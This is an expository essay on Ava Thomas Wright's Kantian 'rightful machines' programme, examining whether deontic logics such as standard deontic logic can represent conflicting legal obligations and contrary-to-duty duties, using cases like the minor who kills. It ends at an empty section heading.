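# Deontic logics for rightful machines, and whether they can express the demands of justice

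## Rightful machines and the logic of obligation

A rightful machine is an autonomous machine, such as a self-driving car, whose conduct conforms to principles of justice and to the public law of a legitimate state. The philosopher Ava Thomas Wright developed the idea between 2018 and 2023 from Immanuel Kant's philosophy of law. It belongs to machine ethics, the field concerned with building machines that weigh moral considerations in their decisions. Wright starts from law, in particular the duties that people may rightfully enforce against one another, whereas some researchers in the field ask which ethical theory a machine should follow or which choices most people would want it to make. For a machine to act on such duties, someone has to write them in a form that a program can process. The usual candidate is deontic logic, the branch of logic that deals with obligation, permission and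 prohibition.

### What "explicitly" adds

The abstract of *A Deontic Logic for Programming Rightful Machines* (2020), a conference poster by Wright, adds to the definition the condition that the machine be "explicitly moral". The word "explicitly" goes back to a 2006 article on the nature and difficulty of machine ethics, in which the philosopher James Moor distinguished implicit ethical agents, which behave acceptably because their designers built them to avoid bad outcomes, from explicit ethical agents, which represent ethical categories and reason with them. A car with a device that caps its speed at 30 miles an hour is an implicit agent. It will keep to a limit of 30 but can still break a limit of 20, because it has no representation of the limit. An explicit agent would store the rule as data, establish which zone it had entered and derive the permitted speed.

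Wright does not insist on the condition everywhere. In the master's thesis that began the programme, *Rightful Machines* (2018), she allowed that the system governing such a machine need not implement a deontic logic explicitly, though she found it hard to see how one could work without consulting some organised body of legal knowledge. In a 2022 book chapter with the same title, she wrote that symbolic programming, machine learning or a hybrid might produce the required conformity. *A Deontic Logic for Programming Rightful Machines*, a 2023 workshop paper, closes by calling an autonomous agent a rightful machine if it acts in accordance with a consistent and legitimate set of laws, a condition that, as worded, concerns only conduct.

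A car that has learned to drive from records of lawful driving, and contains no representation of any statute, is rightful under the 2023 wording as long as it complies with the law, but not under the 2020 wording. The logic matters under both wordings, because somebody has to work out what the law requires of the car before anybody can tell whether it complied. When two laws require incompatible things, a record of lawful driving will not settle what the law requires.

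### Right and virtue

Kant divided his *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) into a doctrine of right and a doctrine of virtue. Duties of right concern outward conduct, and other people may rightfully enforce them, which they may not do with duties of virtue, which are ethical. Wright illustrates the division with promises. Everyone has a moral duty to keep a promise, but it becomes a duty of right only if the promise meets the public criteria of a contract: an offer, an acceptance, and something of value given in return. A builder who finishes the job only for fear of a lawsuit has fully met the duty of right. The corresponding duty of virtue also requires the builder to keep the promise because it is the right thing to do.

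Wright's thesis and the 2022 chapter give different reasons why nobody may enforce virtue. The thesis argues that a threat can produce the outward act but never the ethical motive for doing it. The chapter argues that people can reasonably dispute what duties of virtue require in particular cases. The second reason matters more for machines, because a machine's motives may be nobody's concern, while disputes about what ethics requires arise whether a person or a machine is acting.

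According to Kant's Universal Principle of Right, conduct is rightful whenever it "can coexist with the freedom of every other under universal law". Freedom here means independence from constraint by another person's choice. A motorist who parks across a neighbour's driveway violates the principle, because the neighbour can then drive out only when the motorist chooses, and a rule allowing everyone to do this would leave no one's driveway secure. The principle defines permission by a relation among everyone's actions, so nobody can apply it to one action in isolation. Wright infers that the right of freedom has no definition outside a system of equal rights.

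### The case for building on right

The first of Wright's three reasons for basing a machine on duties of right rather than duties of virtue is that duties of right are more precise. A lawyer can state fairly exactly what a Minnesota statute requires of people at the scene of an accident, but nobody can state as exactly what the duty of virtue to help others requires of a given person on a given afternoon. It is uncertain how much this helps a programmer, and Wright's own estimate has come down. In *Rightful Machines and Dilemmas*, a 2019 conference paper, she called duties of right "much easier" to capture in a governance system, but in the 2022 chapter she called conformity with them "somewhat easier" to achieve. The later wording is safer, because many legal duties depend on standards such as reasonable care, which a program cannot test for as it tests for a signature. When Wright encodes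 the law of murder for a sample program, she reduces it to an intentional act that causes a person's death and leaves out the finer points of "malice aforethought". The law must supply such details to meet Kant's demand for precision, as she notes in a footnote, but existing statutes meet that demand only in part.

Another reason concerns motive. Wright draws on Marcello Guarini and Ryan Tonkens to pose a dilemma for anyone building an ethical machine. If the machine cannot freely choose the principle it acts on, it can only imitate ethical action. If it can, installing a coercive ethical control system violates its freedom. Duties of right avoid the first difficulty because they require only outward conformity. Wright is more guarded about the second, arguing that a coercive control system "might not" violate the rights even of a truly autonomous machine, because others may rightfully enforce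 duties of right.

Wright thinks perhaps the most important reason is that a machine that enforced an ethical ideal would be paternalistic, because it would impose that ideal on people who do not share it. Her example of where this could lead is the Moral Machine experiment, a vast online survey about car accidents in which respondents tended to spare people of higher status. She writes that machines that conform to duties of right will "by definition" respect everyone's equal freedom. This is true only because the definition already includes conformity to principles of justice, so it gives no assurance about a machine programmed with the statutes of an actual state.

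Statutes also contain many contested ethical judgments. In some American states an injured person who was partly at fault recovers nothing, while in others fault counts for little or nothing. Wright's thesis notes that a handful of states impose a duty of easy rescue, although Anglo-American law generally doesn't require people to help strangers. Each of these rules reflects a view of blame or solidarity that a thoughtful citizen could reject. One can fairly ask why a machine that carries out a legislature's opinion wrongs people any less than one that carries out its designers' opinion.

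Wright replies with Kant's argument for public authority. Kant holds that reason alone cannot determine exactly what people owe one another in particular cases. People are also moral equals, so each may do what seems right and good to her, and none has the standing to make law for the rest, enforce it or judge disputes under it. Without a state, a dispute about rights therefore has no competent judge, even if everyone involved is perfectly conscientious. Anyone who imposes an answer on a neighbour may wrong that neighbour, even if the answer is good. Kant's solution is a decision that all make for all, because nobody can wrong herself by what she decides about herself. Such a decision comes from the united will of a people, which acts through a legislature, an executive and courts. The decisions of these institutions therefore take priority over private ethical judgment wherever rights are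 in dispute, which Wright calls the priority of right.

On this view, only the legislature is entitled to settle the matter, even if the designers hold the same opinion. Neighbouring states settle it differently, but this doesn't count against the law. Both negligence rules are rightfully enforceable, each in its own state.

Wright states the limit of this reply most clearly in the 2023 paper. A law that violates fundamental rights of freedom, independence or equality is illegitimate and imposes no duty to obey, but a law that is unwise, or unjust in some lesser way, may still bind. Kant's test is whether a whole people could possibly consent to the law. The objection therefore still applies in a smaller form, because someone has to decide whether a statute is legitimate before a machine acts on it. If the manufacturer decides, the system again depends on a private judgment about justice.

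It is debatable how much of Kant a reader must accept along with this. Brecher and Hirsch (2026), introducing *Law and Morality in Kant*, describe a long-running dispute. Some scholars, including Arthur Ripstein, hold that Kant's legal philosophy is independent of the categorical imperative, his supreme principle of morality, which permits acting only on principles that one could will as universal law. Others hold that right must be derived from it. In her thesis, Wright reads "universal law" in the Universal Principle of Right as a reference to the categorical imperative, yet her profile on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, describes the programme as free of controversial Kantian premises. That description seems right for the points about precision, motive and paternalism. But the argument for public authority depends on the premise that reason leaves people's rights indeterminate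 until a state settles them, which anyone who believes in fully determinate natural rights will deny.

### Obligation, permission and prohibition in symbols

McNamara and Prakken's *Introduction* to deontic logic traces the field's beginnings as an academic discipline to a 1951 paper by Georg Henrik von Wright. In the field's basic notation, a letter such as p stands for a statement about conduct, for instance "the driver stops". The sign ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and → means "if … then". Three operators go in front of such statements.

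| Formula | Reading | A legal sentence of this kind | Equivalent formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Op | p is obligatory | "Drivers must stop at this sign." | ¬P¬p, F¬p |
| Pp | p is permissible | "Residents may park here." | ¬O¬p, ¬Fp |
| Fp | p is forbidden | "No stopping outside the base." | O¬p, ¬Pp |

Any one of the operators can define the other two. For example, "residents may park" means that they have no duty not to park. Wright usually omits F and writes a prohibition as O¬p, which means there is a duty to refrain, whereas ¬Op means only that there is no duty to act. A shop might have no duty to refund a customer who changes her mind, but that does not mean it has a duty to refuse her. Rights can also be defined in terms of duties. One person has a claim-right to an act when another person has a duty to perform it for her, though the operator O alone does not show who owes the duty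 to whom.

Most legal rules are conditional. "Anyone who earns more than the threshold must file a return" becomes e → Or, where e stands for earning that much and r for filing. Given the fact e, the obligation Or follows.

In a conflict of obligations, an agent has both a duty to do something and a duty not to do it, written Op ∧ O¬p. Wright borrows an example from the legal theorists Pablo Navarro and Jorge Rodríguez. One traffic law requires drivers to stop at stop signs, and another forbids them to stop in front of military bases. Then a local agency puts up a stop sign in front of a base. Drivers there cannot comply with both laws, although each law is sensible enough and nobody in government intended the conflict. A contradiction in ordinary logic requires a statement and its negation, such as Op ∧ ¬Op, so the two duties do not yet contradict each other. Whether they lead to a contradiction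 depends on the principles that a given deontic logic adds.

### The case of the minor who kills

Wright's main test case comes from a 1991 article on conflicts of norms by the Argentine legal philosopher Carlos Alchourrón. A criminal statute requires the punishment of anyone who intentionally kills a person. Another statute forbids punishing minors. A court now has before it a minor who has intentionally killed someone. Let k stand for "the accused has intentionally killed a person", m for "the accused is a minor" and p for "the court punishes the accused". The case then consists of two rules and two facts:

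- k → Op
- m → O¬p
- k
- m

The first rule and the fact k yield Op, and the second rule and the fact m yield O¬p. The court therefore must punish the accused and must not punish her.

Lawyers often resolve such conflicts by applying the more specific rule over the more general one, or the later statute over the earlier one, but neither maxim helps here. Neither rule is a special case of the other, since the homicide statute also covers adults and the statute on minors also covers those who have not killed, and the example includes no dates. The court could restore consistency by writing an exception for minors into the homicide statute, writing an exception for killers into the statute on minors, or ranking one statute above the other, but the two statutes provide no basis for choosing among these options.

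Wright's 2023 paper gives the second rule first as m → O¬p and later as m → ¬Op. Under the later form, the statute only relieves the court of a duty to punish, and the two rules' conclusions, Op and ¬Op, contradict each other outright. A statute that forbids punishment should be written as m → O¬p, so the rule takes that form from here on. Wright also adds the assumption that punishment always consists in incarceration, p → c, which allows a check on whether a logic also derives a duty to incarcerate, Oc. Each logic below is tested on these same facts and rules.

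Wright has alternated between non-monotonic logic and belief revision. The 2018 thesis favours, with reservations, a non-monotonic logic, in which a new premise can undo an earlier conclusion, and proposes implementing it in answer set programming, a form of logic programming. *Rightful Machines and Dilemmas* (2019) leans towards belief revision, the theory of how to add and remove sentences while keeping the whole set consistent. The 2020 poster returns to non-monotonic logic, in a "credulous" version that commits to exactly one consistent outcome. The 2022 chapter leans towards belief revision again, and the 2023 paper returns to the credulous logic, this time with code for the minor who kills and for a shooting in self-defence. Wright has kept the premise throughout that the laws a state enforces must be consistent with one another.

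## Does justice require laws that cannot conflict?

Kant denied that anyone can be under two conflicting duties. If he was right about legal duties, the court judging the young killer has a duty to punish her or a duty not to, but not both, and a rightful machine would only need to determine which. Wright thinks that legislatures do create conflicting duties, but that a state may not enforce them until it has resolved the conflict.

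### Kant's argument

The claim appears in the introduction to the *Metaphysics of Morals*, at page 224 of volume 6 of the standard Academy edition. Wright's thesis and two of her papers mistakenly cite it as 7:224, but volume 7 contains other works. *Kant vs. White on Conflicts of Duty* (2016), an essay in the online magazine Cato Unbound, quotes the same passage and cites it correctly. Kant places the passage among the concepts "common to Jurisprudence and Ethics", so he meant it to hold for both legal and ethical duties, although Wright's thesis assigns it to the doctrine of virtue.

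In William Hastie's 1887 translation, *The Metaphysic of Morals*, the argument has four steps:

1. Obligation is the necessity of a free action under a categorical imperative of reason.
2. Two opposite rules cannot both be necessary at the same time.
3. If it is a duty to act on one rule, then acting on the opposite rule is not a duty, and is even contrary to duty.
4. A collision of duties is therefore "entirely inconceivable".

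The second step would be trivial if "necessary" meant that nothing else could happen, but people breach their duties every day, so Kant must mean that reason leaves no acceptable alternative. On that reading, the step is plausible for commands of reason, since reason would contradict itself if it required both an act and its omission. It is less plausible for positive laws such as traffic rules, which Kant himself defines as laws that oblige nobody until a lawgiver enacts them. A parliament can enact a rule in March and its opposite in June, even if reason could not require both.

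Wright puts the argument into symbols and supports it differently. Suppose someone has a duty to do a and a duty not to do it (Oa ∧ O¬a). Complying with both would mean doing and not doing the same thing (a ∧ ¬a), which is impossible. Nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, so nobody can have both duties.

This version relies on an unstated principle that logicians call aggregation, which combines two duties, Oa and O¬a, into a single duty with an impossible content, O(a ∧ ¬a). A guest who has promised to attend two weddings at the same hour can keep either promise, and neither promise requires her to be in two places at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly notes that it seems odd for standard deontic logic to treat having two conflicting obligations as no different from being obliged to bring about a contradiction. Anyone who rejects aggregation can hold that the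 guest has both duties and that each is possible to fulfil.

Kant does leave room for something that feels like a conflict. A person can have two grounds of obligation, or reasons for a duty, one of which is too weak to create a duty. When grounds conflict, he writes, the stronger ground prevails. He expressly denies that the stronger obligation prevails, since the weaker ground was never an obligation.

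Scholars disagree about what these grounds are. The philosopher Mark D. White reads the passage as letting a strong ground for helping someone outweigh a strict duty such as truthfulness. The essay in Cato Unbound rejects this reading, using the example of a teenage guitarist who has resolved to take every chance to perform. When a bar manager asks whether he is over 21, his resolution conflicts with the duty not to lie. The resolution gives way because it was only a rule he had made for himself and never bound him. Timmermann (2013), in *Kantian Dilemmas?*, also finds no genuine dilemmas in Kant, but holds that the losing ground rests on a valid argument that the agent correctly judges to apply. This can explain why people reasonably feel regret after a hard choice. *Ein Konflikt in der Maxime* (2023), an article comparing Kant with the moral theories of his time, holds that resolving such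 conflicts depends on both a consistent theory and conscientious judgment in practice.

It would be convenient to treat the two statutes in the case of the minor as grounds of this kind, one of which fails to bind the court. But Timmermann confines conflicting grounds to ethical duty, and Wright agrees that they have no place in law, because legal duties concern outward conduct, regardless of anyone's grounds for performing them. This reason does not seem sufficient. A person's motive for obeying a statute is irrelevant, but a ground of obligation is whatever makes the act a duty, and a statute could well be such a ground.

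Kant's argument for public authority provides a better reason for distinguishing the two. On that argument, one person's weighing of grounds binds nobody else. If two statutes conflict, a public body has to decide between them.

### Enacted law and enforceable law

At the stop sign outside the military base, one traffic law requires drivers to stop and another forbids it. Wright does not accept Kant's claim as a description of law because such a conflict is conceivable and could arise even under a thoroughly rational legislature. Someone might reply that the driver can have only one true legal obligation. Wright answers in *A Deontic Logic for Programming Rightful Machines* that this is already a claim about what the law ought to require. Neither law mentions the other, so reading them more closely will not reveal which obligation is the "true" one.

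She therefore distinguishes two levels. The descriptive level is the law as enacted, where contradictory obligations occur. The prescriptive level consists of the obligations that officials may rightfully enforce, and these must be consistent. Kant's claim is false at the descriptive level, but justice demands that it hold at the prescriptive level.

The argument for that demand starts from the connection between right and force. Kant explains in *The Metaphysics of Morals* that a creditor's right to payment is a right to have the debtor compelled to pay, in a way compatible with everyone's freedom, and not just a right to appeal to the debtor's conscience. Wrongdoing hinders freedom, and compulsion is rightful when it counteracts that hindrance.

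This reasoning fails at the base. If the police fine a driver for not stopping, they counter a breach of the stop-sign law, but they also penalise her for obeying the law about bases. That penalty looks like a new hindrance that someone else could rightfully counter, and so on. Wright describes the same kind of regress in dilemmas of legal duty generally. She concludes that enforcing either duty is both rightful and wrongful, so nobody can determine whether it is right.

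Her main argument appeals to Kant's test of possible consent. A state that enforces contradictory duties uses force against people whatever they do, which makes the force arbitrary, and nobody can consent to arbitrary force. So the state may enforce neither duty at the base until a legislature, court or executive agency has settled the matter. In *Rightful Machines and Dilemmas*, Wright calls this a second-order principle of justice. Each traffic law would be enforceable on its own, but the principle applies to the whole set of duties that the state proposes to enforce. Consistency is only one of several requirements, since a law that reserves high office for one hereditary class can be consistent even though a whole people could not consent to it.

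Wright doesn't extend the demand to ethics. She allows that ethical values may be irreconcilable and that some ethical dilemmas may have no rational solution. Since nobody may enforce ethical duties, these conflicts don't subject anyone to arbitrary force. Here she departs from Kant, who ruled out collisions in both domains.

The consent argument proves somewhat less than it seems to. Suppose that the police always fine drivers who stop outside the base and never fine those who drive on. The two laws still conflict as written, but the fines are predictable and a well-informed driver can avoid them. Wright can answer that the police have then ranked the laws without authority. That is a good answer, but it changes the complaint from arbitrary force to who made the decision.

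Contracts raise a different difficulty. An owner who contracts to sell the same house to two buyers owes it to both, and he took on both duties voluntarily. The law does not excuse him because he can't perform both. Typically a court will order him to transfer the house to one buyer and pay damages to the other. This counts against any view on which conflicting legal duties cancel each other. But it fits Wright's account of enforcement, because the court has replaced one of the duties with a duty to pay, and the owner can comply with the resulting orders.

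### Three senses of consistency

So far "consistent" has meant that people can obey all the laws together, but the definition also needs to specify in what circumstances. One of the ten problems in *Ten Philosophical Problems in Deontic Logic* (Hansen, Pigozzi and van der Torre, 2007) is when a set of norms counts as coherent.

The best-known answer comes from Ruth Barcan Marcus's 1980 article *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency*. According to PhilArchive's summary, Marcus argued that moral dilemmas are real but do not make a moral code inconsistent. Principles are consistent if people can obey all of them in at least one possible world. Two stricter definitions require that people can obey all of them in the situation at hand, or in every possible situation.

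| Where people must be able to obey all the laws together | The two traffic laws |
|---|---|
| In at least one possible situation | Pass, because all stop signs could stand well away from bases |
| In every possible situation | Fail, because an agency could put a sign outside a base |
| In the situation at hand | Fail for a driver at the base once the sign is up |

Laws that are consistent in every possible situation are consistent in the current situation, and laws that are consistent in the current situation are consistent in at least one. The reverse does not hold. The two traffic laws were consistent until the agency put up the sign, even though their text has not changed. Similarly, a court can obey the statutes on both homicide and minors as long as no minor kills anyone.

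Marcus wanted to defend moral codes against the charge that a single dilemma shows them to be incoherent. Her definition is enough for that, but it is too weak as a standard for legislation. Suppose one statute requires the punishment of every killer and another forbids the punishment of any killer. These are consistent in her sense because nobody would break either one in a world without killers. The obvious repair is to require a possible situation in which each law applies to someone and people can still obey them all. The two statutes on killers fail this test, but the traffic laws still pass, since a country can have both bases and stop signs without ever putting them together.

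It is too much to ask legislators to foresee and prevent every possible conflict between laws. Forty yes-or-no facts about a case can combine in more than a trillion ways, and some combinations depend on later decisions by other people, such as where an agency puts a sign. A legislature could settle most conflicts without foreseeing them by enacting a general clause under which the later statute always prevails. This would bring the law close to complete consistency, but a just legislature would also want defensible outcomes, and under this clause whether a child goes to prison would depend on which of two bills parliament passed later.

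Justice can demand consistency without qualification only in the situation at hand, and the demand falls on those who enforce the law. A judge has one set of facts and needs no foresight. The driver at the base is worse placed, because she has to act before any court has ruled, but under Wright's principle nobody may punish her for either choice while the conflict remains open. Once a court has heard her case, the legislature knows about the problem and can't plead limited foresight to the next driver. Justice can therefore ask legislators to take reasonable care in drafting, to set up bodies that can resolve conflicts, and to fix those that come to light. Marcus drew a similar lesson from moral dilemmas, that people should arrange their lives and institutions to minimize them.

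Wright does not distinguish these senses. She writes that the laws at the prescriptive level should be "completely consistent", and she seems to mean consistent in every possible situation. But her method in *A Deontic Logic for Programming Rightful Machines* resolves one case at a time and allows each rule to be defeated in later conflicts, so it secures consistency only for the case at hand. Her argument from arbitrary force also supports only this narrower consistency, since officials use force only in actual cases.

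### Earlier versions of the ideal

Georg Henrik von Wright adopted one of the stricter senses of consistency in *Norm and Action* (1963), where he called a set of commands consistent if, under any condition, it is logically possible to obey all the commands that apply. In *Normative Inconsistency* (2017), Payette finds the same underlying conception in the work of the philosopher Charles Hamblin, despite a very different formal framework, and relates it to Marcus.

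Von Wright's reason for the requirement was that a rational will cannot aim at incompatible things. He later described deontic logic as a study of the conditions for rational norm-giving. His reason explains well what is wrong with a parent who orders a child to close the window and to leave it open, but it explains less about the stop sign. There, the legislature wanted two things that are compatible in most places, and a different body created the conflict. No single will was irrational, yet the driver still faces two penalties. Wright's argument covers her case because it depends on what the state does to people, regardless of what any lawgiver intended.

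The legal philosopher Lon Fuller gave a more practical reason to avoid contradictory rules. In *The Morality of Law* (1964) he listed them among eight ways an attempt to make law can fail. He argued that ordering a man to do something and then punishing him for it defeats the purpose of guiding conduct by rules, even though there is nothing illogical in it. One of his examples of contradictory rules is an American food and drug statute that let inspectors enter a factory with the owner's permission but also made it a crime for the owner to refuse. In 1952 the Supreme Court declined to uphold a conviction under the statute because it did not give fair warning of what it prohibited.

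For Fuller, freedom from contradiction is largely a matter of degree. A legal system can survive some contradictions, and only a complete failure means there is no law at all. Wright holds that even one unresolved conflict makes enforcement wrongful in the case where it arises. The two positions are compatible, because Fuller was assessing whole legal systems and Wright is asking whether an official may use force on a particular person. The food and drug case fits both, since the factory owner escaped punishment but the Court did not question the rest of the statute book.

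Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin offer a way to describe inconsistent law without contradicting oneself, which neither of these accounts does. They distinguished norms from propositions about norms, a distinction Alchourrón had set out in a 1969 article. When a legislature requires drivers to stop, it issues a norm, which is neither true nor false. A lawyer who says that the traffic code requires drivers to stop is describing the code, and her statement is true or false. She can truly say that the code both requires and forbids drivers to stop outside the base, just as a reporter can truly say that two witnesses contradicted each other.

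Wright's descriptive level consists of statements like the lawyer's. But the distinction does not support her demand that someone resolve the conflict, because a description of inconsistent law can be accurate and complete without resolving it. Alchourrón was a legal positivist, and as Wright notes in *Rightful Machines and Dilemmas*, he looked for the source of law's authority outside its formal properties. On her reading of Kant, law's authority comes partly from its form, which includes the requirement that each person's freedom be able to coexist with everyone else's.

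### Can rights conflict?

The same question arises about rights, since a claim-right held by one person imposes a duty on another. Hillel Steiner, in *An Essay on Rights* (1994), argues that a just set of rights must be "compossible", meaning that everyone can fulfil all the corresponding duties together. People appeal to rights when they disagree about what is valuable and need to settle who may do what. If the rights conflicted, that disagreement would remain.

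Steiner prevents conflicts between rights through their content. Every action takes up space and uses physical things for some time, so two actions obstruct each other only if they need the same thing at the same time. He therefore treats rights as something like property titles, each of which gives one person exclusive control over particular things at particular times. If one neighbour controls a shared driveway on weekdays and the other at weekends, neither can breach the other's right by exercising their own. Such rights are consistent in every possible situation, without anyone having to foresee particular disputes.

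Jeremy Waldron's article *Rights in Conflict* (1989) starts from a different account of rights, Joseph Raz's, on which a person has a right when one of her interests is important enough to put others under a duty. One interest can support many duties. The interest in not being tortured supports a duty not to torture, but also duties to investigate complaints and to set up institutions that prevent torture. Money and time are limited, so duties of this kind will sometimes compete. Even a single right can conflict with itself when several people hold it. If two swimmers are drowning and the only lifeguard can reach just one, each still has an interest strong enough to require a rescue. This conflict does not come from careless drafting, and Waldron concludes that conflicts of rights are more or less inevitable on this account.

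This dispute is partly about the word "right". Steiner uses it for the final allocation of what people may demand, and Waldron for the considerations that go into such an allocation. Wright could then accept both views. Waldron's rights would be part of what a legislature or court has to work on, and Steiner's compossibility would be a condition on what it may finally enforce.

Steiner and Waldron still disagree about the status of the losing claim afterwards. On Steiner's account, the swimmer whom the lifeguard did not reach had no right to be rescued in those circumstances, so nobody wronged her. On Waldron's account, her interest keeps its force and can support further duties, such as explaining the choice to her family or hiring a second lifeguard. Waldron seems right about this, and erasing the losing claim would lose information that a legislature needs. But the lifeguard, like the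 court in the case of the minor, still needs to know what to do now, which a list of important interests doesn't settle.

Steiner also differs from Kant in deriving the compossible titles from a theory of justice, whereas Kant thinks that only a public authority can make people's rights determinate. If a theory had already allocated the titles, a Kantian court would have little to decide. That allocation would also fit poorly with the statutes, now much of modern law, that protect interests such as a child's interest in not going to prison.

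### Four tests for a deontic logic

Given Wright's two levels, a deontic logic of the law must admit contradictions in the law as enacted and require an authority to resolve them before anyone enforces the result. She adds that the resolution must be precise and have at least a minimal rational justification. These requirements give four tests, which the case of the minor who kills illustrates.

1. *Describe the conflict.* From the two statutes and the two facts, the logic must be able to derive both Op and O¬p as what the enacted law requires, without going on to derive absurdities. Standard deontic logic makes Kant's no-conflict claim an axiom, so it is in difficulty here from the start.
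2. *Require a resolution.* It is not enough to report that the accused is a minor and a killer and leave her punishment open. At the prescriptive level the court either has a duty to punish her or does not.
3. *Make the resolution precise.* An exception for minors turns the homicide statute into (k ∧ ¬m) → Op, and an exception for killers turns the other statute into (m ∧ ¬k) → O¬p. Whichever the court chooses, or if it ranks the statutes instead, the logic should show which rule gave way and under what condition.
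4. *Justify it from authoritative sources.* The exception or ranking must rest on existing laws, orders or judgments, and a programmer's preference will not do. Since Wright asks only for a minimal justification, courts in two states could resolve the case in opposite ways and both meet the standard.

The second and fourth tests are hard to pass together in this case because the two statutes give no reason to prefer either outcome. A program with no other basis for a decision can either rule without a justification or refer the case to someone with the authority to decide it.

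## Standard deontic logic

Standard deontic logic, or SDL, is the system against which logicians usually measure other deontic logics. It is a tidied version of the one von Wright proposed in 1951. Computer scientists have used it to model groups of software agents that are subject to norms, as *Modeling Normative Multi-Agent Systems from a Kelsenian Perspective* (Braga, Haeulser and Santos, 2017) mentions. SDL has two serious faults as a logic of law. One of its axioms rules out conflicts of obligation, and it has no good way to express the duties that arise when somebody breaches another duty.

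### The axioms

The language is ordinary propositional logic plus the operator O, which turns one sentence into another. P and F are abbreviations, with Pp, for instance, standing for ¬O¬p. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* gives three kinds of axiom and two rules:

- Every tautology of propositional logic is an axiom.
- Axiom K is O(p → q) → (Op → Oq). If a conditional is obligatory and its first part is obligatory, so is its second part.
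- Axiom D is Op → ¬O¬p. If p is obligatory, its negation is not.
- Modus ponens allows one to infer q from p and p → q.
- Necessitation makes Op a theorem whenever p is a theorem.

Necessitation has the odd result that logical truths are obligatory. For example, it is obligatory that the driver stops or does not stop. Few logicians defend this result on its merits, but it does little harm, and necessitation places SDL in a family of modal logics that mathematicians understand well. Together with K, necessitation also yields a useful principle, inheritance: if p logically implies q, then Op implies Oq. If p → q is a theorem, necessitation gives O(p → q), and K turns this into Op → Oq. A driver who must stop and signal must therefore stop. SDL does not contain Op → p, which would mean that nobody ever breaches a duty.

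D can be written as Op → Pp, meaning that whatever is obligatory is also permitted. Because Pp is defined as ¬O¬p, D is equivalent by propositional logic to ¬(Op ∧ O¬p), which means that obligations cannot conflict. People often accept D without noticing when they adopt the traditional classification of acts, in which every act is exactly one of obligatory, forbidden or optional. The encyclopedia shows that, given the usual definitions, this classification is equivalent to D. Anyone who accepts it is therefore committed to denying that the driver at the military base can have two conflicting duties.

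### Acceptable worlds

Logicians interpret these formulas with possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be. Each world has a set of acceptable alternatives, worlds in which everything obligatory in the first world happens. Op is true in a world if p holds in all of its acceptable alternatives, Pp if p holds in at least one, and Fp if p holds in none. SDL adds one condition, seriality, which requires every world to have at least one acceptable alternative.

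That condition makes D true. Suppose the driver ought to stop (Op). Then she stops in every acceptable alternative, and by seriality there is at least one. "She does not stop" is false in that alternative, so O¬p is false. Without seriality, a world might have no acceptable alternatives. Every sentence would then hold trivially in all of them and everything would be obligatory, so deleting D is not enough to accommodate conflicting obligations.

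One can also start from a ranking of worlds as better or worse. Goble (2003), in *Preference Semantics for Deontic Logic Part I*, proves that SDL is the logic of rankings that are reflexive, transitive and connected (of any two worlds, one is at least as good as the other). Dropping all three conditions gives a weaker logic in which obligations can conflict. Applied to law, SDL therefore presupposes a ranking that meets these conditions. Outside the base, however, a world in which the driver stops satisfies one traffic law, a world in which she drives on satisfies the other, and the authorities have enacted nothing that settles which is better.

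### The court's premises

In the case of the minor who kills, the statutes k → Op and m → O¬p, together with the facts k and m, yield both Op and O¬p. By D, Op implies ¬O¬p, which contradicts O¬p. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so one can derive both that the court must incarcerate the accused (Oc) and that it need not.

Even without the facts of the case, the two statutes and D entail ¬(k ∧ m), which means that the accused is not a minor who has intentionally killed someone. Two acts of parliament cannot establish that. If such a case arises, the court cannot accurately state the law and the facts together in SDL without contradiction. In *A Deontic Logic for Programming Rightful Machines*, Wright rejects SDL as a description of enacted law for this reason.

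Putting the operator in front of each statute, as O(k → p) and O(m → ¬p), makes the statutes consistent with k and m. But Op no longer follows from k, because O concerns acceptable worlds and k is a fact about the actual one. The two formulas do entail O¬(k ∧ m), which means that minors ought not to kill, but this is uncontroversial and does not help a court decide about punishment.

On Wright's view, the duties that a state enforces must not conflict. SDL is unsuitable even as a final check on duties that an authority has already reconciled, because it also produces contradictions from laws that do not conflict. Even a reliable check of this kind would only flag an inconsistent set, without indicating which rule to change.

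### Duties that arise from breach

Much of the law concerns what people must do after something has gone wrong. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* gives the example of library borrowers, who ought to return books on time and must pay a fine if they don't. The duty to pay the fine is a contrary-to-duty obligation, which is a duty that applies only if someone has breached another duty. Compensation, punishment and apology all depend on such duties.

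Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963 that SDL is poor at representing obligations that arise when another obligation is violated. In his example, Jones ought to go and help his neighbours. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming. Jones doesn't go. In a legal version, let d stand for "the driver damages the garden wall" and r for "the driver pays the owner compensation".

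1. The driver ought not to damage the wall: O¬d.
2. It ought to be that if she does not damage it, she does not pay: O(¬d → ¬r).
3. If she damages it, she ought to pay: d → Or.
4. She damages it: d.

An ordinary legal system could contain these rules, and the four sentences seem consistent and independent, meaning that none follows from the others. In SDL, however, sentences 1 and 2 give O¬r by axiom K, and sentences 3 and 4 give Or. Together, these results contradict D. Sentences 2 and 3 can each be written with O in front of the whole conditional or only in front of its second part, but none of the four combinations makes the sentences both consistent and independent.

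| Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| O(¬d → ¬r) | d → Or | The four sentences contradict one another |
| ¬d → O¬r | d → Or | Sentence 2 follows from sentence 4 |
| O(¬d → ¬r) | O(d → r) | Sentence 3 follows from sentence 1 |
| ¬d → O¬r | O(d → r) | Sentence 2 follows from 4, and sentence 3 from 1 |

The redundancies are a problem because the same reasoning also yields the opposite conditionals. In propositional logic, a conditional is true whenever its first part is false. If the driver has hit the wall, both ¬d → O¬r and ¬d → Or are therefore true. Likewise, O¬d means that no acceptable world contains damage, so "if there is damage, she pays" and "if there is damage, she drives off" both hold trivially in all of them. A legislature that prohibited damage without mentioning compensation would therefore have enacted both O(d → r) and a duty to drive off if there is damage.

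The same puzzle arises in criminal law without any minors. Suppose nobody may kill, it ought to be that people who have not killed go unpunished, anyone who kills must be punished, and an adult has killed. The first pair of translations in the table then makes a conflict-free criminal code contradictory as soon as someone commits a crime.

Dropping D removes the formal contradiction but leaves both Or and O¬r, although intuitively the driver has only the duty to pay. The "pragmatic oddity" also remains, because O¬d and Or together imply O(¬d ∧ r), a duty both to leave the wall undamaged and to pay compensation for damaging it.

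### Conditional obligation

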